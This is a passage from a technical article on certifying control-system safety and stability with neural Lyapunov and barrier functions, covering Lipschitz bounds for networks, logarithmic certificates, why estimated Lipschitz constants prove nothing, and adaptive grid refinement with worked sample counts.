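| Residual as a whole | not needed | 0.3 |

The policy pulls the state back towards zero, but the first two formulas treat that pull as extra stretching. The first estimate is about 23 times too large, and the same overestimate with six variables would multiply the number of samples by about 140 million. It is therefore better to simplify the closed loop, or ideally the residual, before bounding its derivative.

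Raising $\alpha$ reduces the number of samples needed because it lowers the Lipschitz constant, down to $L_V L_f$ at $\alpha = 1$, and increases $q$ wherever $V$ is positive. In the two-variable test by Mulagaleti and Del Prete, the sample count with one radius for the whole set fell from 2.79 million to 2.06 million as the certified $\alpha$ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. The certificate still proves invariance but allows $V$ to fall further in a single step.

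### Upper bounds on the slope of a network

A feed-forward network alternates matrices with activation functions. Common activations, such as tanh and ReLU (the larger of its input and zero), never change faster than their input. A network can therefore stretch distances by at most the product of its matrices' norms. In the 1-norm, a matrix's norm is its largest column sum of absolute values, which is very quick to compute.

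The product is valid everywhere but usually too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. Computing the smallest valid constant exactly is intractable for large networks. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, tighten the product in two ways and illustrate both on a network with inputs $a$ and $b$:

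$$V(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4a - b) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

The first matrix has column sums 5 and 2, and the second has 1 and 2, so the product bound is $5 \times 2 = 10$.

The first neuron responds strongly to $a$ but counts only half as much in the output as the second. Weighted norms account for this by working backwards from the output. The largest column sum of the second matrix is 2, so the first neuron gets weight 1/2 and the second gets weight 1. With these weights, the columns of the first matrix sum to $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + 1 = 3$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + 1 = 1.5$, and the bound drops to $3 \times 2 = 6$. Badings and colleagues prove that this backward pass finds the best weights for a bound of this product form.

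The weights left over at the inputs also show that $V$ changes by at most 6 per unit of $a$ and 3 per unit of $b$. A grid can therefore be twice as coarse along $b$ at the same threshold, which halves the number of samples.

The other improvement uses the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$. For the linear half, one can multiply the two matrices before taking the norm, so that entries of opposite sign cancel. Here the product matrix is $(2\;\;1)$, with norm 2, and the bound becomes $\tfrac12(2 + 6) = 4$. Each extra layer doubles the number of combinations the formula averages over.

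For this network, the Lipschitz constant of 4 is exact, because $V = 4a - b$ wherever only the first neuron is active. Lowering the constant from 10 to 4 reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 6 with two variables. With 12 variables, the same improvement would reduce it by a factor of about 60,000. Semidefinite programs can also give tight global bounds, but the computation they need grows quickly with the size of the network.

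**Bounds for one cell.** A global constant has to cover the steepest place in the region, and most cells are elsewhere. Interval bound propagation instead bounds $V$ separately on each cell. Badings and colleagues use it for the function's value at the current state and keep a Lipschitz bound for the next state. They describe the intervals as usually tighter. For the network above, with cells of half-width 0.1, the possible drop of $V$ below its value at the centre is:

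| Centre $(a,b)$ | True drop | Interval bound | With $L = 4$ | With $L = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(-1,-2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| $(1,2)$ | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In the first cell both neurons are off, so $V$ is constant. In the last cell both are on, and the interval bound is looser than the global one because it treats the two neurons as if their inputs varied independently. Both bounds are valid, so a program can use whichever is tighter in each cell.

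**Networks with a built-in constant.** A designer can also rescale each matrix during training so that its norm never exceeds 1. The whole network then has $L = 1$ by construction, so nobody has to bound it afterwards. But the product bound is still loose, and the true slope of such a network is often well below 1. This limits how far $V$ can rise between the boundary and the interior, so the looseness reduces $m$ instead of inflating $L$.

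### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues made their larger change to the certificate. They study systems with random disturbances and want to prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the system reaches a target without entering the unsafe states. They start with a positive function $W$ that is at most 1 at the initial states, is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at the unsafe states, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. Such a function climbs from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ with probability at most $1-\rho$. Small values of $W$ mark safe states, so $1/(1-\rho) - W$ takes the place of $V$.

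$W$ must be steep when the probability $\rho$ is high. For $\rho = 0.9999$, it has to rise from 1 to 10,000, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $9{,}999/d$, where $d$ is the distance between the initial and unsafe states. Badings and colleagues instead train $w = \ln W$, which only has to rise from 0 to 9.2, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as $9.2/d$.

Taking the logarithm of $W$ can help, although multiplying $W$ by a constant would not. $W$ changes little near the initial states and enormously near the unsafe ones, so a single Lipschitz constant for $W$ applies the steepest rate of change to every cell. Changes in $\log W$ correspond to relative changes in $W$, which can be similar in size throughout the region.

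The test for a cell is

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,w(x_i^+)}\big] < w_{\text{low}} - \varepsilon K ,$$

where $x_i^+$ is the random next state from the sample $x_i$, $w_{\text{low}}$ is a lower bound on $w$ over the cell, $\varepsilon$ is the covering radius in the 1-norm, and $K$ is the constant of $w$ multiplied by that of the closed loop. Moving from the sample to another state in the cell raises $w$ at the next state by at most $\varepsilon K$. That multiplies the average of $W$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon K}$, which the subtraction of $\varepsilon K$ on the logarithmic scale cancels exactly.

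Their numerical example uses $\rho = 0.9999$ and a cell with $w_{\text{low}} = 5$, where $W$ is at least 148.4. The figures correspond to $K = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The logarithmic test passes if the average of $W$ at the next state is below 145.5. The constant for $W$ itself is 10,000 times larger, so the ordinary test subtracts 200 and requires an average below −51.6, which is impossible because $W$ is positive. To accept an average of 145.5, the ordinary test would need $\varepsilon \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The logarithmic test can therefore use a mesh more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, or at least 3,600 times fewer samples with two variables.

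This example covers one cell and does not use the weighted norms. For a fine mesh, the gain is roughly $1/(1-\rho)$ divided by the value of $W$ in the cell. It is therefore about 10,000 per dimension where $W = 1$ and disappears where $W$ approaches 10,000, next to the unsafe states. Badings and colleagues report that with both improvements they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent.

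### Why an estimated constant proves nothing

Bounding $L$ is laborious, so people often estimate it by computing the quotient $|V(x) - V(y)|/\|x - y\|$ for many pairs of states, or the size of the gradient at many states, and taking the largest result. The certificate needs an upper bound on $L$, but this estimate is only a lower bound, because the quotient or gradient may be larger where nobody sampled.

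For example, $V(x) = \cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If these are the sample points, every sampled gradient and every difference quotient between samples is 0, so the estimated constant is 0 and the certificate passes, although $V(0.05) = -1$. Testing random pairs of points would quickly reveal the error for this function, but is much less likely to detect a steep slope confined to a small part of a 12-dimensional region.

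The theorem of Mulagaleti and Del Prete assumes upper bounds on both $L_V$ and $L_f$. Established methods can bound $L_V$ for a neural network. $L_f$ describes the closed loop, whose controller solves a small optimization problem at each state. To estimate it, they suggest taking the largest quotient over many sampled pairs, which they acknowledge gives a lower bound. They also mention a sound alternative, combining a bound on the controller with the open-loop dynamics. Unless their estimate of 1.43 for $L_f$ is a true upper bound, the samples in their test are not a proof. Allowing for a 10 percent error in that estimate would raise their sample count by only about 15 percent when the certified $\alpha$ is 0.4. In higher dimensions a safety factor requires many more samples, and the result is still not a proof.

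A more serious case is Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*. They study electric railways in which three to five substations feed the same overhead line, and each substation's phase angle is a state variable. They train a Lyapunov function $v$ and require $\nabla v \cdot f$, the rate of change of $v$ in continuous time, to lie below $-L_v(1 + L_f)\varepsilon$ at every mesh point. For $L_f$ they use the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$) at the equilibrium alone, and for $L_v$ the largest gradient on the mesh. Both are lower bounds on the true constants, yet they present the result as a certificate. They could have derived a valid upper bound on the slope of $f$ from the parameters of the power network. Those parameters bound every partial derivative because, apart from a linear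 term, the angles enter the dynamics only through cosines, whose slope never exceeds 1.

The formula $L_v(1 + L_f)$ would be wrong for the rate of change even with exact constants. The rate of change is the product of the gradient of $v$ and $f$, so its Lipschitz constant also depends on how quickly the gradient varies, which $L_v$ doesn't limit. For example, if $f = 1$ everywhere and $v(x) = \sin(\omega x)/\omega$, then $L_v = 1$ and $L_f = 0$, so the formula gives 1. But the rate of change is $\cos(\omega x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is $\omega$, which can be arbitrarily large. The formula is correct for the discrete-time difference $v(x^+) - v(x)$.

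The constant is also too small if a mesh covers the equilibrium and every point passes, because a stability check with a valid constant always fails near an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues completed the five-substation case in 2,361 seconds, while a method that verifies with a logical solver had not converged after more than 13 hours. However, this compares the speed of a numerical test with that of a method designed to produce proofs. The simulated railway also recovered from all the faults they report testing, which is useful evidence of stability.

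### Fixing the grid before training

The usual order is to train $V$, measure $m$ and $L$, and then work out the grid. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, fix the grid first, so $\varepsilon$ and $N$ are known before training. They then train the certificate and the controller together until the margin is large enough for that grid.

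With positive values marking safe states, their three conditions are $V \ge 0$ on the initial set, $V < 0$ on the unsafe set, and $V(x^+) \ge V(x)$ everywhere. Let $m$ now be the smallest amount by which any sample satisfies its condition, and let $L$ be the largest Lipschitz constant of the three functions involved. Their validity condition is

$$L\varepsilon \le m .$$

This approach fixes $\varepsilon$ in the certificate inequality and uses training to increase $m/L$. Training enforces smaller Lipschitz bounds on the networks while pushing them to satisfy the conditions at the samples. Once the validity condition holds, the networks need no separate verification. But training has to satisfy the conditions on the full grid, so the number of samples still grows exponentially with state dimension, and they are needed during training instead of in a later verification step.

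A designer can rule out some grids before training. The function must be at least $m$ at every initial sample and at most $-m$ at every unsafe one. It therefore changes by at least $2m$ between any initial sample and any unsafe one, so the two must be at least $2m/L$ apart. Since $m/L$ must be at least $\varepsilon$, training can't succeed on a grid where an initial sample and an unsafe sample are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

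Anand and Zamani need only recorded single steps at the grid points, not a model of the dynamics. But they assume known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics in the state and in the input. Estimating these from the same data would again give lower bounds.

Their third condition is also the invariance residual with $\alpha = 0$, so it has the same problem near a rest point as a stability check. The validity condition can hold there only with exact equality. Using $\alpha > 0$ and checking the residual over the claimed safe set removes this problem if $\alpha V$ at the rest point is large enough to provide the margin.

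Badings and colleagues combine the two orders. Their training loss includes a Lipschitz term for a chosen mesh size, which pushes the network toward a margin large enough to certify with that mesh. A separate verifier then checks the trained network and returns any violations for further training.

### What discounting does to the margin

In reach-avoid problems, where the system must arrive at a target safely, the margin can shrink for a reason that has nothing to do with the network. Li and colleagues describe the target by a reward $r$ that is positive only inside it, and the constraints by a function $c$ that is positive only where the system satisfies them. Along a trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots$, arriving at step $t$ earns

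$$\min\Big\{\gamma^t r(x_t),\ \min_{\tau \le t} \gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\Big\}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 ,$$

and $V$ is the best result over all arrival times and policies under the worst disturbance.

Without the discount factor $\gamma$, $V$ can jump from one value to another, and a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues prove that if the open-loop dynamics stretch distances by at most $L_x$ per step and $\gamma L_x < 1$, then $V$ is Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz constant equal to the larger of those of $r$ and $c$. Since $\gamma$ is positive, discounting doesn't change where $V$ is positive.

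The size of $V$ suffers, however. If a state needs at least $T$ steps to reach the target, then $r \le 0$ at every earlier step, and any later arrival earns at most

$$V(x) \le \gamma^T \max r .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $T = 30$, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.21. At the same $L$, a margin 4.7 times smaller requires a spacing 4.7 times finer, so with $n = 10$ the number of samples can grow by a factor of about 5 million. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same calculation gives a factor of only 20.

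This arithmetic is illustrative rather than measured. For their 10-variable highway problem, Li and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ and simulated up to 30 steps for each certificate, though not every state needs all 30. They certified states with a trajectory bound rather than by sampling $V$. In that bound, the discount only multiplies each clearance by a positive number, so it can't change the sign of the result. A smaller $\gamma$ also favours policies that arrive sooner, which lowers $T$ and recovers some of the loss. However, Li and colleagues warn that when $\gamma$ is near zero, numerical errors can make the values of slow trajectories negative.

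In the trajectory bound, too, an initial error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to $L_x^T\varepsilon$ after $T$ steps, so the radius around each sample must shrink by a factor of $L_x^T$. The discount $\gamma$ that makes $V$ Lipschitz must be below $1/L_x$, so when $L_x > 1$ it shrinks the margin by at least the same factor. When sampling $V$, the best choice of $\gamma$ is therefore just below $1/L_x$.

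A different discount avoids the shrinkage but makes the sign unreliable. For problems that only require avoiding failure, Nakamura and colleagues use

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is positive outside the failure states. A system that can remain at $\ell = 1$ keeps $V = 1$, however long the horizon. They prove that if $\gamma L_x < 1$, the constant of $V$ is at most that of $\ell$ multiplied by the larger of 1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma L_x)$. With the discount of 0.995 from their experiments, this requires $L_x$ below about 1.005, and they caution that their assumptions may not hold for dynamics learned from images.

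But the term $(1-\gamma)\ell(x)$ raises the value of a state that is safe now, even when failure is certain. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ and a state with $\ell = 1$ whose only possible successor is a failure state with $V = -0.05$. The formula gives $0.05 - 0.0475 = 0.0025$, a positive value one step before an unavoidable failure. A designer who uses this discount therefore still has to certify the invariance residual.

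## Refining the grid only where it is needed

A uniform grid has the same spacing everywhere, so the state with the smallest margin determines how fine the whole grid must be. But a sample where $V = 0.9$ proves that $V$ is positive within a distance of $0.9/L$, nine times as far as a sample where $V = 0.1$. Adaptive refinement therefore starts with large cells and splits a cell only if its sample doesn't show whether $V$ is positive throughout it.

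### The algorithm

Each cell is a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$, the distance from $c$ to the farthest corner in the norm that $L$ belongs to. The program starts with one box, or a coarse grid of them, and does the following for each cell:

1. Evaluate $V(c)$.
2. If $V(c) > Lr$, accept the cell, because $V$ is positive throughout it.
3. If $V(c) < -Lr$, reject the cell, because $V$ is negative throughout it.
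4. Otherwise split the cell and add the pieces to the list. If $r$ has already reached the stopping size, mark the cell undecided instead.

The certified region is the union of the accepted cells. The proof is the same as before, except that each cell has its own radius instead of a common $\varepsilon$. If the aim is to show that $V$ is positive on a whole given region, the run can stop at the first centre in it with $V(c) \le 0$, which refutes the claim, but the run continues if the aim is to find where $V$ is positive.

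In the earlier example on the interval from 0 to 1, with $L = 2$ and five cells of radius 0.1, only the cell from 0.6 to 0.8 failed, with a value of 0.06 at its centre. Splitting that cell in two gives centres at 0.65 and 0.75, a radius of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1. If $V$ is linear between the five sampled points, its values at the new centres are about 0.108 and 0.12. Both exceed the threshold, so seven evaluations certify the interval, while a uniform grid with the finer spacing would need ten. If $V$ instead falls as steeply as $L$ allows from 0.7 to 0.65, then $V(0.65) = -0.04$ and the safety claim is false.

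A cell that contains a zero of $V$ cannot be decided at any size, so without a stopping size the program would keep splitting forever. Splitting until $r$ is just below $m/(2L)$ is enough to certify every state with $V \ge m$. A cell that contains such a state has $V(c) \ge m - Lr$, which is greater than $Lr$ at that size, so the cell passes. In the undecided cells $|V|$ is at most $2Lr$, which is less than $m$.

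### Splitting every axis or only one

Halving all $n$ axes of a cell halves its radius and produces $2^n$ children, which is 4 for $n = 2$ and 4,096 for $n = 12$. Halving a single axis produces only two children, but for a 12-dimensional cube it shortens the Euclidean radius by just 3 percent, and the maximum-norm radius stays the same until every axis has been halved. Repeatedly splitting the cube one axis at a time therefore leads to the same 4,096 cells, unless some cells pass the safety check before all 12 axes have been halved.

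Single splits are much better when $V$ is steeper along some axes than others. Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L_i$ per unit along axis $i$, and that the cell has half-width $h_i$ along it. Then $V$ can fall below its value at the centre by at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i h_i .$$

Halving a cell along axis $i$ lowers this bound by $L_i h_i/2$, so the best axis to split is the one with the largest $L_i h_i$. The two-input network of the previous section changes by at most 6 per unit of $a$ and 3 per unit of $b$. On a square cell with half-width 0.1, the bound is 0.9. Splitting $a$ lowers it to 0.6, while splitting $b$ lowers it only to 0.75. If only three of 12 variables have much effect on $V$, halving the cell along those three gives 8 cells, compared with 4,096 from halving it along all 12.

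The sample count includes the failed parents as well as the final cells. With full splits, the parents increase the count by at most a third at $n = 2$ and by almost nothing at $n = 12$. With single splits, there are nearly as many parents as final cells, so the count roughly doubles.

### What a failed cell means

A cell can fail because $V$ is negative somewhere in it, which calls for retraining. It can also fail because the margin is thin, which calls for smaller cells, or because $L$ is too large for that part of the region, which calls for a better bound on $L$.

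If $V(c) \le 0$, the violation is real and refinement cannot remove it. If $V(c)$ is positive, the cause of the failure is still unknown, but the number of cells needed to continue is easy to estimate, since a cell with that centre value passes only once $r < V(c)/L$. With $L = 1$, $r = 0.16$ and $V(c) = 0.03$, the radius has to halve three times, which in six dimensions can produce $8^6 = 262{,}144$ cells. The number will be higher if $V$ is lower elsewhere in the cell.

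Before splitting a cell, it helps to search it for the lowest value of $V$, for example by gradient descent. A negative value is a counterexample. If the search finds nothing much below $V(c)$, the constant $L$ is probably loose there, and interval bound propagation may accept the cell without splitting it. If $V$ does fall across the cell at close to the rate $L$, the margin is small and only smaller cells or more training will help. The search can suggest where to try a tighter bound, but the slopes found along the way can't replace $L$.

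Badings and colleagues' verifier includes such a check. It gives each cell its own mesh size and refines a failing cell only if a finer mesh could remove the violation. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) separates real from spurious failures in the related problem of proving that a neural network stays within a fixed error of the true dynamics. Its verifier replaces the dynamics on each box with a linear approximation and an error bound, so a state may appear to break the limit only because the approximation is crude. The verifier therefore evaluates the true dynamics at that state. If the network's error is within the limit, the verifier splits the box in two; otherwise it reports a counterexample.

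The grid can also be refined during training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns certificates for systems with continuous random noise, adds cells to a region when its training loss stalls above zero. It refines rarely at first and more often as the losses approach zero, to find cells that already satisfy their constraint but lack a proof. It also merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the constraint by a comfortable margin. A stalled loss is weaker evidence than the sign of $V(c)$, though, because the loss can also stall when the network cannot satisfy the constraint.

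### How much refinement saves on a ball

Let $V(x) = 1 - \|x\|$ in the Euclidean norm, so that $L = 1$ and the zero level set is the unit sphere. The task is to certify the states with $V \ge 0.1$, which form a ball of radius 0.9. This choice of $V$ is the best case for $V/L$ because $V$ is the signed distance to the zero level set.

A uniform cover uses balls of radius 0.1. By volume it needs about $(0.9/0.1)^n = 9^n$ of them. An adaptive cover can use a ball of radius $1 - \rho$ at distance $\rho$ from the origin, since that is the value of $V$ there. Dividing the volume of each thin shell by the volume of the balls that fit its distance, and adding up the shells, gives

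$$N \approx \int_0^{0.9} \frac{n\rho^{n-1}}{(1-\rho)^n}\,d\rho \;=\; n\int_0^9 \frac{t^{n-1}}{1+t}\,dt , \qquad t = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

| $n$ | Uniform | Adaptive | Saving | Uniform with one variable fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81 | 13 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 4 | 6,600 | 840 | 7.8 | 730 |
| 6 | 530,000 | 62,000 | 8.5 | 59,000 |
| 8 | $4.3 \times 10^{7}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{6}$ | 8.9 | $4.8 \times 10^{6}$ |
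| 10 | $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{8}$ | 9.1 | $3.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 12 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ | 9.3 | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ |

In any dimension, refinement reduces the sample count by a factor of at most 10, or $1/m$, because $1 + t$ is at most 10 throughout the integral. This is roughly the same as removing one state variable, so the adaptive count for 12 variables is about the uniform count for 11. For small $m$, halving the margin multiplies the adaptive count by about $2^{n-1}$, compared with $2^n$ for the uniform grid.

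The saving is limited because in high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, where $V$ is small. With two variables, $V$ is below 0.2 in 21 percent of the region, which contains 64 percent of the adaptive balls. With 12 variables, these figures rise to 76 percent and more than 99.9 percent. The large cells in the middle therefore replace only a small share of the samples.

Both counts are underestimates, because they assume balls that fill space without overlapping. Cubic cells raise them by the factor found earlier, about 1,100 at $n = 12$. A program that splits boxes also can't place the centres freely, so cells at the edge of the region may have to use half the radius, as in the stopping rule. This can raise the counts by up to another factor of $2^n$ for both uniform and adaptive grids.

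Rejecting cells can take more balls than accepting them. At $n = 12$, a cube of width 2 around the unit ball has about 3,000 times the ball's volume. By the same kind of count, rejecting the states with $V \le -0.1$ takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ balls, eleven times as many as accepting the states with $V \ge 0.1$. To certify only the states with $V \ge m$, the program can drop a cell as soon as $V(c) < m - Lr$, because every state in the cell then has $V < m$. This lowers the number of balls for the rejected states to about $2 \times 10^8$.

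### Layers of equal value

Mulagaleti and Del Prete choose the spacing in advance, according to the value of $V$, instead of testing cells and splitting them. They divide the claimed safe set into layers. Let $v_i$ be the lowest value of $V$ in layer $i$. Every sample $x$ has to pass the test

$$V(x^+) - (1-\alpha)V(x) \ge \delta ,$$

but the final claim is for a larger number $\bar\alpha$:

$$V(x^+) - (1-\bar\alpha)V(x) \ge 0 .$$

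The left side of the claim exceeds the left side of the test by $(\bar\alpha - \alpha)V(x)$. At a sample in layer $i$ it is therefore at least $\delta + (\bar\alpha - \alpha)v_i$. Its Lipschitz constant is $L_V L_f + (1-\bar\alpha)L_V$, so the samples prove the claim throughout the layer if the covering radius satisfies

$$\varepsilon_i \le \frac{\delta + (\bar\alpha - \alpha)\,v_i}{L_V L_f + (1-\bar\alpha)L_V} .$$

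Layers deep inside the set have a larger $v_i$ and can have sparser samples. If $\bar\alpha = \alpha$, the radius is the same in every layer, and dividing the set into layers doesn't reduce the number of samples.

The levels come from a recursion. For states in a given layer, the samples guarantee a lower bound on $V$ one step later, and that bound becomes the lowest value of the next layer out. With $\bar\alpha = 0.4$ the levels start at the maximum of $V$, 1.003, and continue with 0.664, 0.441 and 0.293 towards a limit of about 0.0087. The certified set ends at this limit, slightly inside the zero level set. The results for the two-variable test, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, were:

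| $\bar\alpha$ | Samples, one radius | Layers | Samples, layered | Saving | Lowest $V$ in the set | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 10.2 | 0.0086 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 16.4 | 0.00425 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 18.5 | 0.00168 | 5.7 s |

The first row agrees with the formula. With $L_V = 1.6854$ and $L_f = 1.4325$, the outermost layer has a radius of $0.01173/3.426 = 0.00342$, and the innermost one about 0.042. A sample on the edge of the set has $V = 0.00866$, so by the test its next value is at least $0.8 \times 0.00866 + 0.01 = 0.01693$. For another state within 0.00342 of the sample, the next value can be lower by at most $L_V L_f \varepsilon = 0.00827$. That leaves at least 0.00866, which is the value on the edge, so the trajectory stays in the set but with no margin.

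The formula also predicts how much the single-radius counts fall from row to row, to within about 1 percent. But the counts themselves are too large for a cubic grid. The set lies in a ring between radii 0.4 and 2.8, so a cubic grid at the first row's radius would need at most about a million samples. The counts do fit the paper's formula for random samples, which at 95 percent confidence gives 2.79 million for an area of about 12. If the counts come from that formula, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence and has the gap near the edges described earlier.

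Using more layers saves samples but not necessarily time. Mulagaleti and Del Prete report that verification took longer with more layers, and attribute this to rejection sampling. To fill a layer, the program draws points from a larger, simpler region and discards those outside the layer. The layers become thin quickly. In the first row, the last 16 of the 32 layers together span a range of $V$ only about 0.0013 wide, so nearly every draw for them is rejected. Mulagaleti and Del Prete give no time for the single-radius run. They also tried equally wide layers, which consistently needed more samples than the recursion.

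Splitting boxes avoids the wasted draws and can use the actual residual at each centre, while the layers rely on the smallest value that the test guarantees. But the layers' radii are known before the run starts, so a GPU can test all the samples in parallel.

The published test had only two variables. If we use the first row's radii on the ball example and assume every sample just passes the test, the number of samples falls by a factor of about 10 at $n = 2$ and 16 at $n = 12$, and never by more than 18. Value layers also reduce the count by a nearly fixed factor, so it still grows exponentially.

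### When a coarser mesh takes longer

An older experiment shows that refinement can slow a run down even with two variables. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied systems with random noise. They trained a function $v$ that must fall on average at every step outside a target set. A grid point $x$ passes if the average of $v$ at the next state is below $v(x) - L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant for the one-step change in $v$. Whenever a point fails, the program returns to training and then checks again.

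They refined the grid in two ways. After four unsuccessful rounds the program multiplied $\varepsilon$ by 0.2 everywhere, which in two dimensions means 25 times as many points. The other method, on-demand refinement, started only if $v$ fell on average at every grid point, so that no point was a true violation and only the Lipschitz term $L\varepsilon$ stood in the way. The program then divided each failing cell into cells with a tenth of the mesh size, which in two dimensions means 100 pieces, and gave up as soon as one of the pieces failed. They ran two systems with and without the on-demand method:

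| System | On-demand refinement | Rounds | Mesh $\varepsilon$ | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-variable linear system with clipped control | no | 4 | 0.002 | 559 s |
| Two-variable linear system with clipped control | yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 s |
| Inverted pendulum | no | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 s |
| Inverted pendulum | yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 s |

On the pendulum, on-demand refinement saved three rounds of training and made the run 11 times faster. On the linear system, it saved no rounds, and the run took more than five times as long even though the final mesh was five times coarser. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of on-demand refinement depends on the system. With only one timing per setting, the experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion.

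They don't report where the extra time went, but the refinement rule suggests an explanation. The listed mesh of 0.01 describes only the cells that passed without splitting. Cells that failed were split down to 0.001, finer than the 0.002 mesh used in the run without on-demand refinement. If nearly all cells had failed at 0.01, the refined grid would have had four times as many points as a uniform grid at 0.002. The program also loses all the work from an abandoned attempt and may repeat that work after the next round of training. A comparison of refinement methods should therefore count every evaluation, including those in abandoned attempts.

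### Cells that grow away from an equilibrium

Refinement saves far more when the margin is thin only near a single point. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, certify that a continuous-time system approaches an equilibrium $x^*$. They use the distance $\|x - x^*\|$ instead of learning a Lyapunov function. This distance may grow for a while, as long as it has shrunk enough at some moment within a fixed time.

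Their program simulates a trajectory from the centre $x$ of a ball of radius $r$. Let $x(t)$ be the state at time $t$, and let $\beta$ be the decay rate to be certified. The constant $L_f$ here bounds the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and is negative if they converge. The whole ball passes if at some moment $t$ within the time limit

$$e^{\beta t}\big(\|x(t) - x^*\| + r e^{L_f t}\big) \;\le\; \|x - x^*\| - r .$$

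The left side covers the worst trajectory starting in the ball, and the right side is the distance from the equilibrium to the nearest state in the ball. The trajectory must also be back inside the region at that moment, which the inequality already ensures if the region is a ball around the equilibrium in the same norm.

This condition allows cells to grow with distance from the equilibrium. If trajectories approach the equilibrium exponentially, $\|x(t) - x^*\|$ is at most a fixed fraction of the starting distance, so a ball twice as far away can have twice the radius. For the system $\dot x = -x$, where $L_f = -1$, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $t = 3$, the condition holds for $r$ up to 0.635 times the distance. This allows a radius of 0.013 at distance 0.02 and 0.44 at distance 0.7.

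A check of this kind must leave out a small ball of radius $r_0$ around the equilibrium, so it proves that trajectories end up near the equilibrium, not that they converge to it. Siegelmann and colleagues point out that a uniform cover of a region of radius $R$ would need balls smaller than $r_0$ everywhere, which means at least on the order of $(R/r_0)^n$ balls. They instead divide the region into shells whose radii shrink by a constant factor, and scale the covering balls with the shells. Each shell then needs about the same number of balls, and the number of shells grows only with $\ln(R/r_0)$.

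The number of balls per shell is still exponential in $n$. Let $\lambda$ be the system's true decay rate and $g = (\lambda - \beta)/(\lambda + L_f)$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the certified rate is below the true one. If the distance to the equilibrium never overshoots its exponential bound, their theorem gives

$$N \le \frac{3en}{g}\;3^{\,n(1+1/g)}\,\ln\frac{R}{r_0} .$$

For $g$ close to 1 the exponential part is $9^n$, and for $g = 1/2$ it is $27^n$. Certifying a rate close to the true one therefore takes a very large number of samples.

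The ball example did so much worse because its margin vanishes on an entire sphere. Smaller margins require smaller cells, and it takes more of them to cover the sphere, whereas each shell around a point needs the same number. In general, if the margin grows in proportion to the distance from a set of dimension $k$, the adaptive count grows like $(1/m)^k$, or like $\ln(1/m)$ when $k = 0$. With six variables, dividing $m$ by 10 multiplies a uniform count by a million. It multiplies an adaptive count by about 100,000 if the margin vanishes on a five-dimensional surface, but only adds a few shells if the margin vanishes at a point.

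In practice Siegelmann and colleagues use cubes. They surround the excluded cube with $3^n - 1$ cubes of the same size, forming a cube three times as wide. They then surround this larger cube in the same way, and so on. After four layers, the whole cube is 81 times as wide as the excluded one. With two variables this takes 32 cells, compared with 6,560 for a uniform grid of the smallest cubes. With six variables it takes 2,912 instead of $2.8 \times 10^{11}$, and with 12 it takes 2.1 million instead of $8 \times 10^{22}$.

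The program starts with these grids and splits any cell that fails into $3^n$ smaller cubes, or 729 with six variables. The middle cube has the same centre as its parent, so the program could reuse the parent's trajectory. For each cell, the program computes the best decay rate it can certify for the whole cell and the best rate for the centre's trajectory alone. Splitting can't raise the certified rate above the centre's rate, so the gap between them is the most that further splitting could gain. The program splits the cells with the lowest certified rates until the relative gap at the worst cell is below a threshold or it reaches its limit on refinements.

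They compared this with sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function by convex optimization. The test systems had random quadratic terms, with $R = 0.7$ and $r_0 = 0.01$. Because the derivatives of such systems are linear in the state, the program could compute $L_f$ exactly from the corners of a box instead of estimating it from samples.

| Variables | Strength of the quadratic terms | Certified rate, refinement | Certified rate, sum of squares | Time, refinement | Time, sum of squares |
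| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.1 s |
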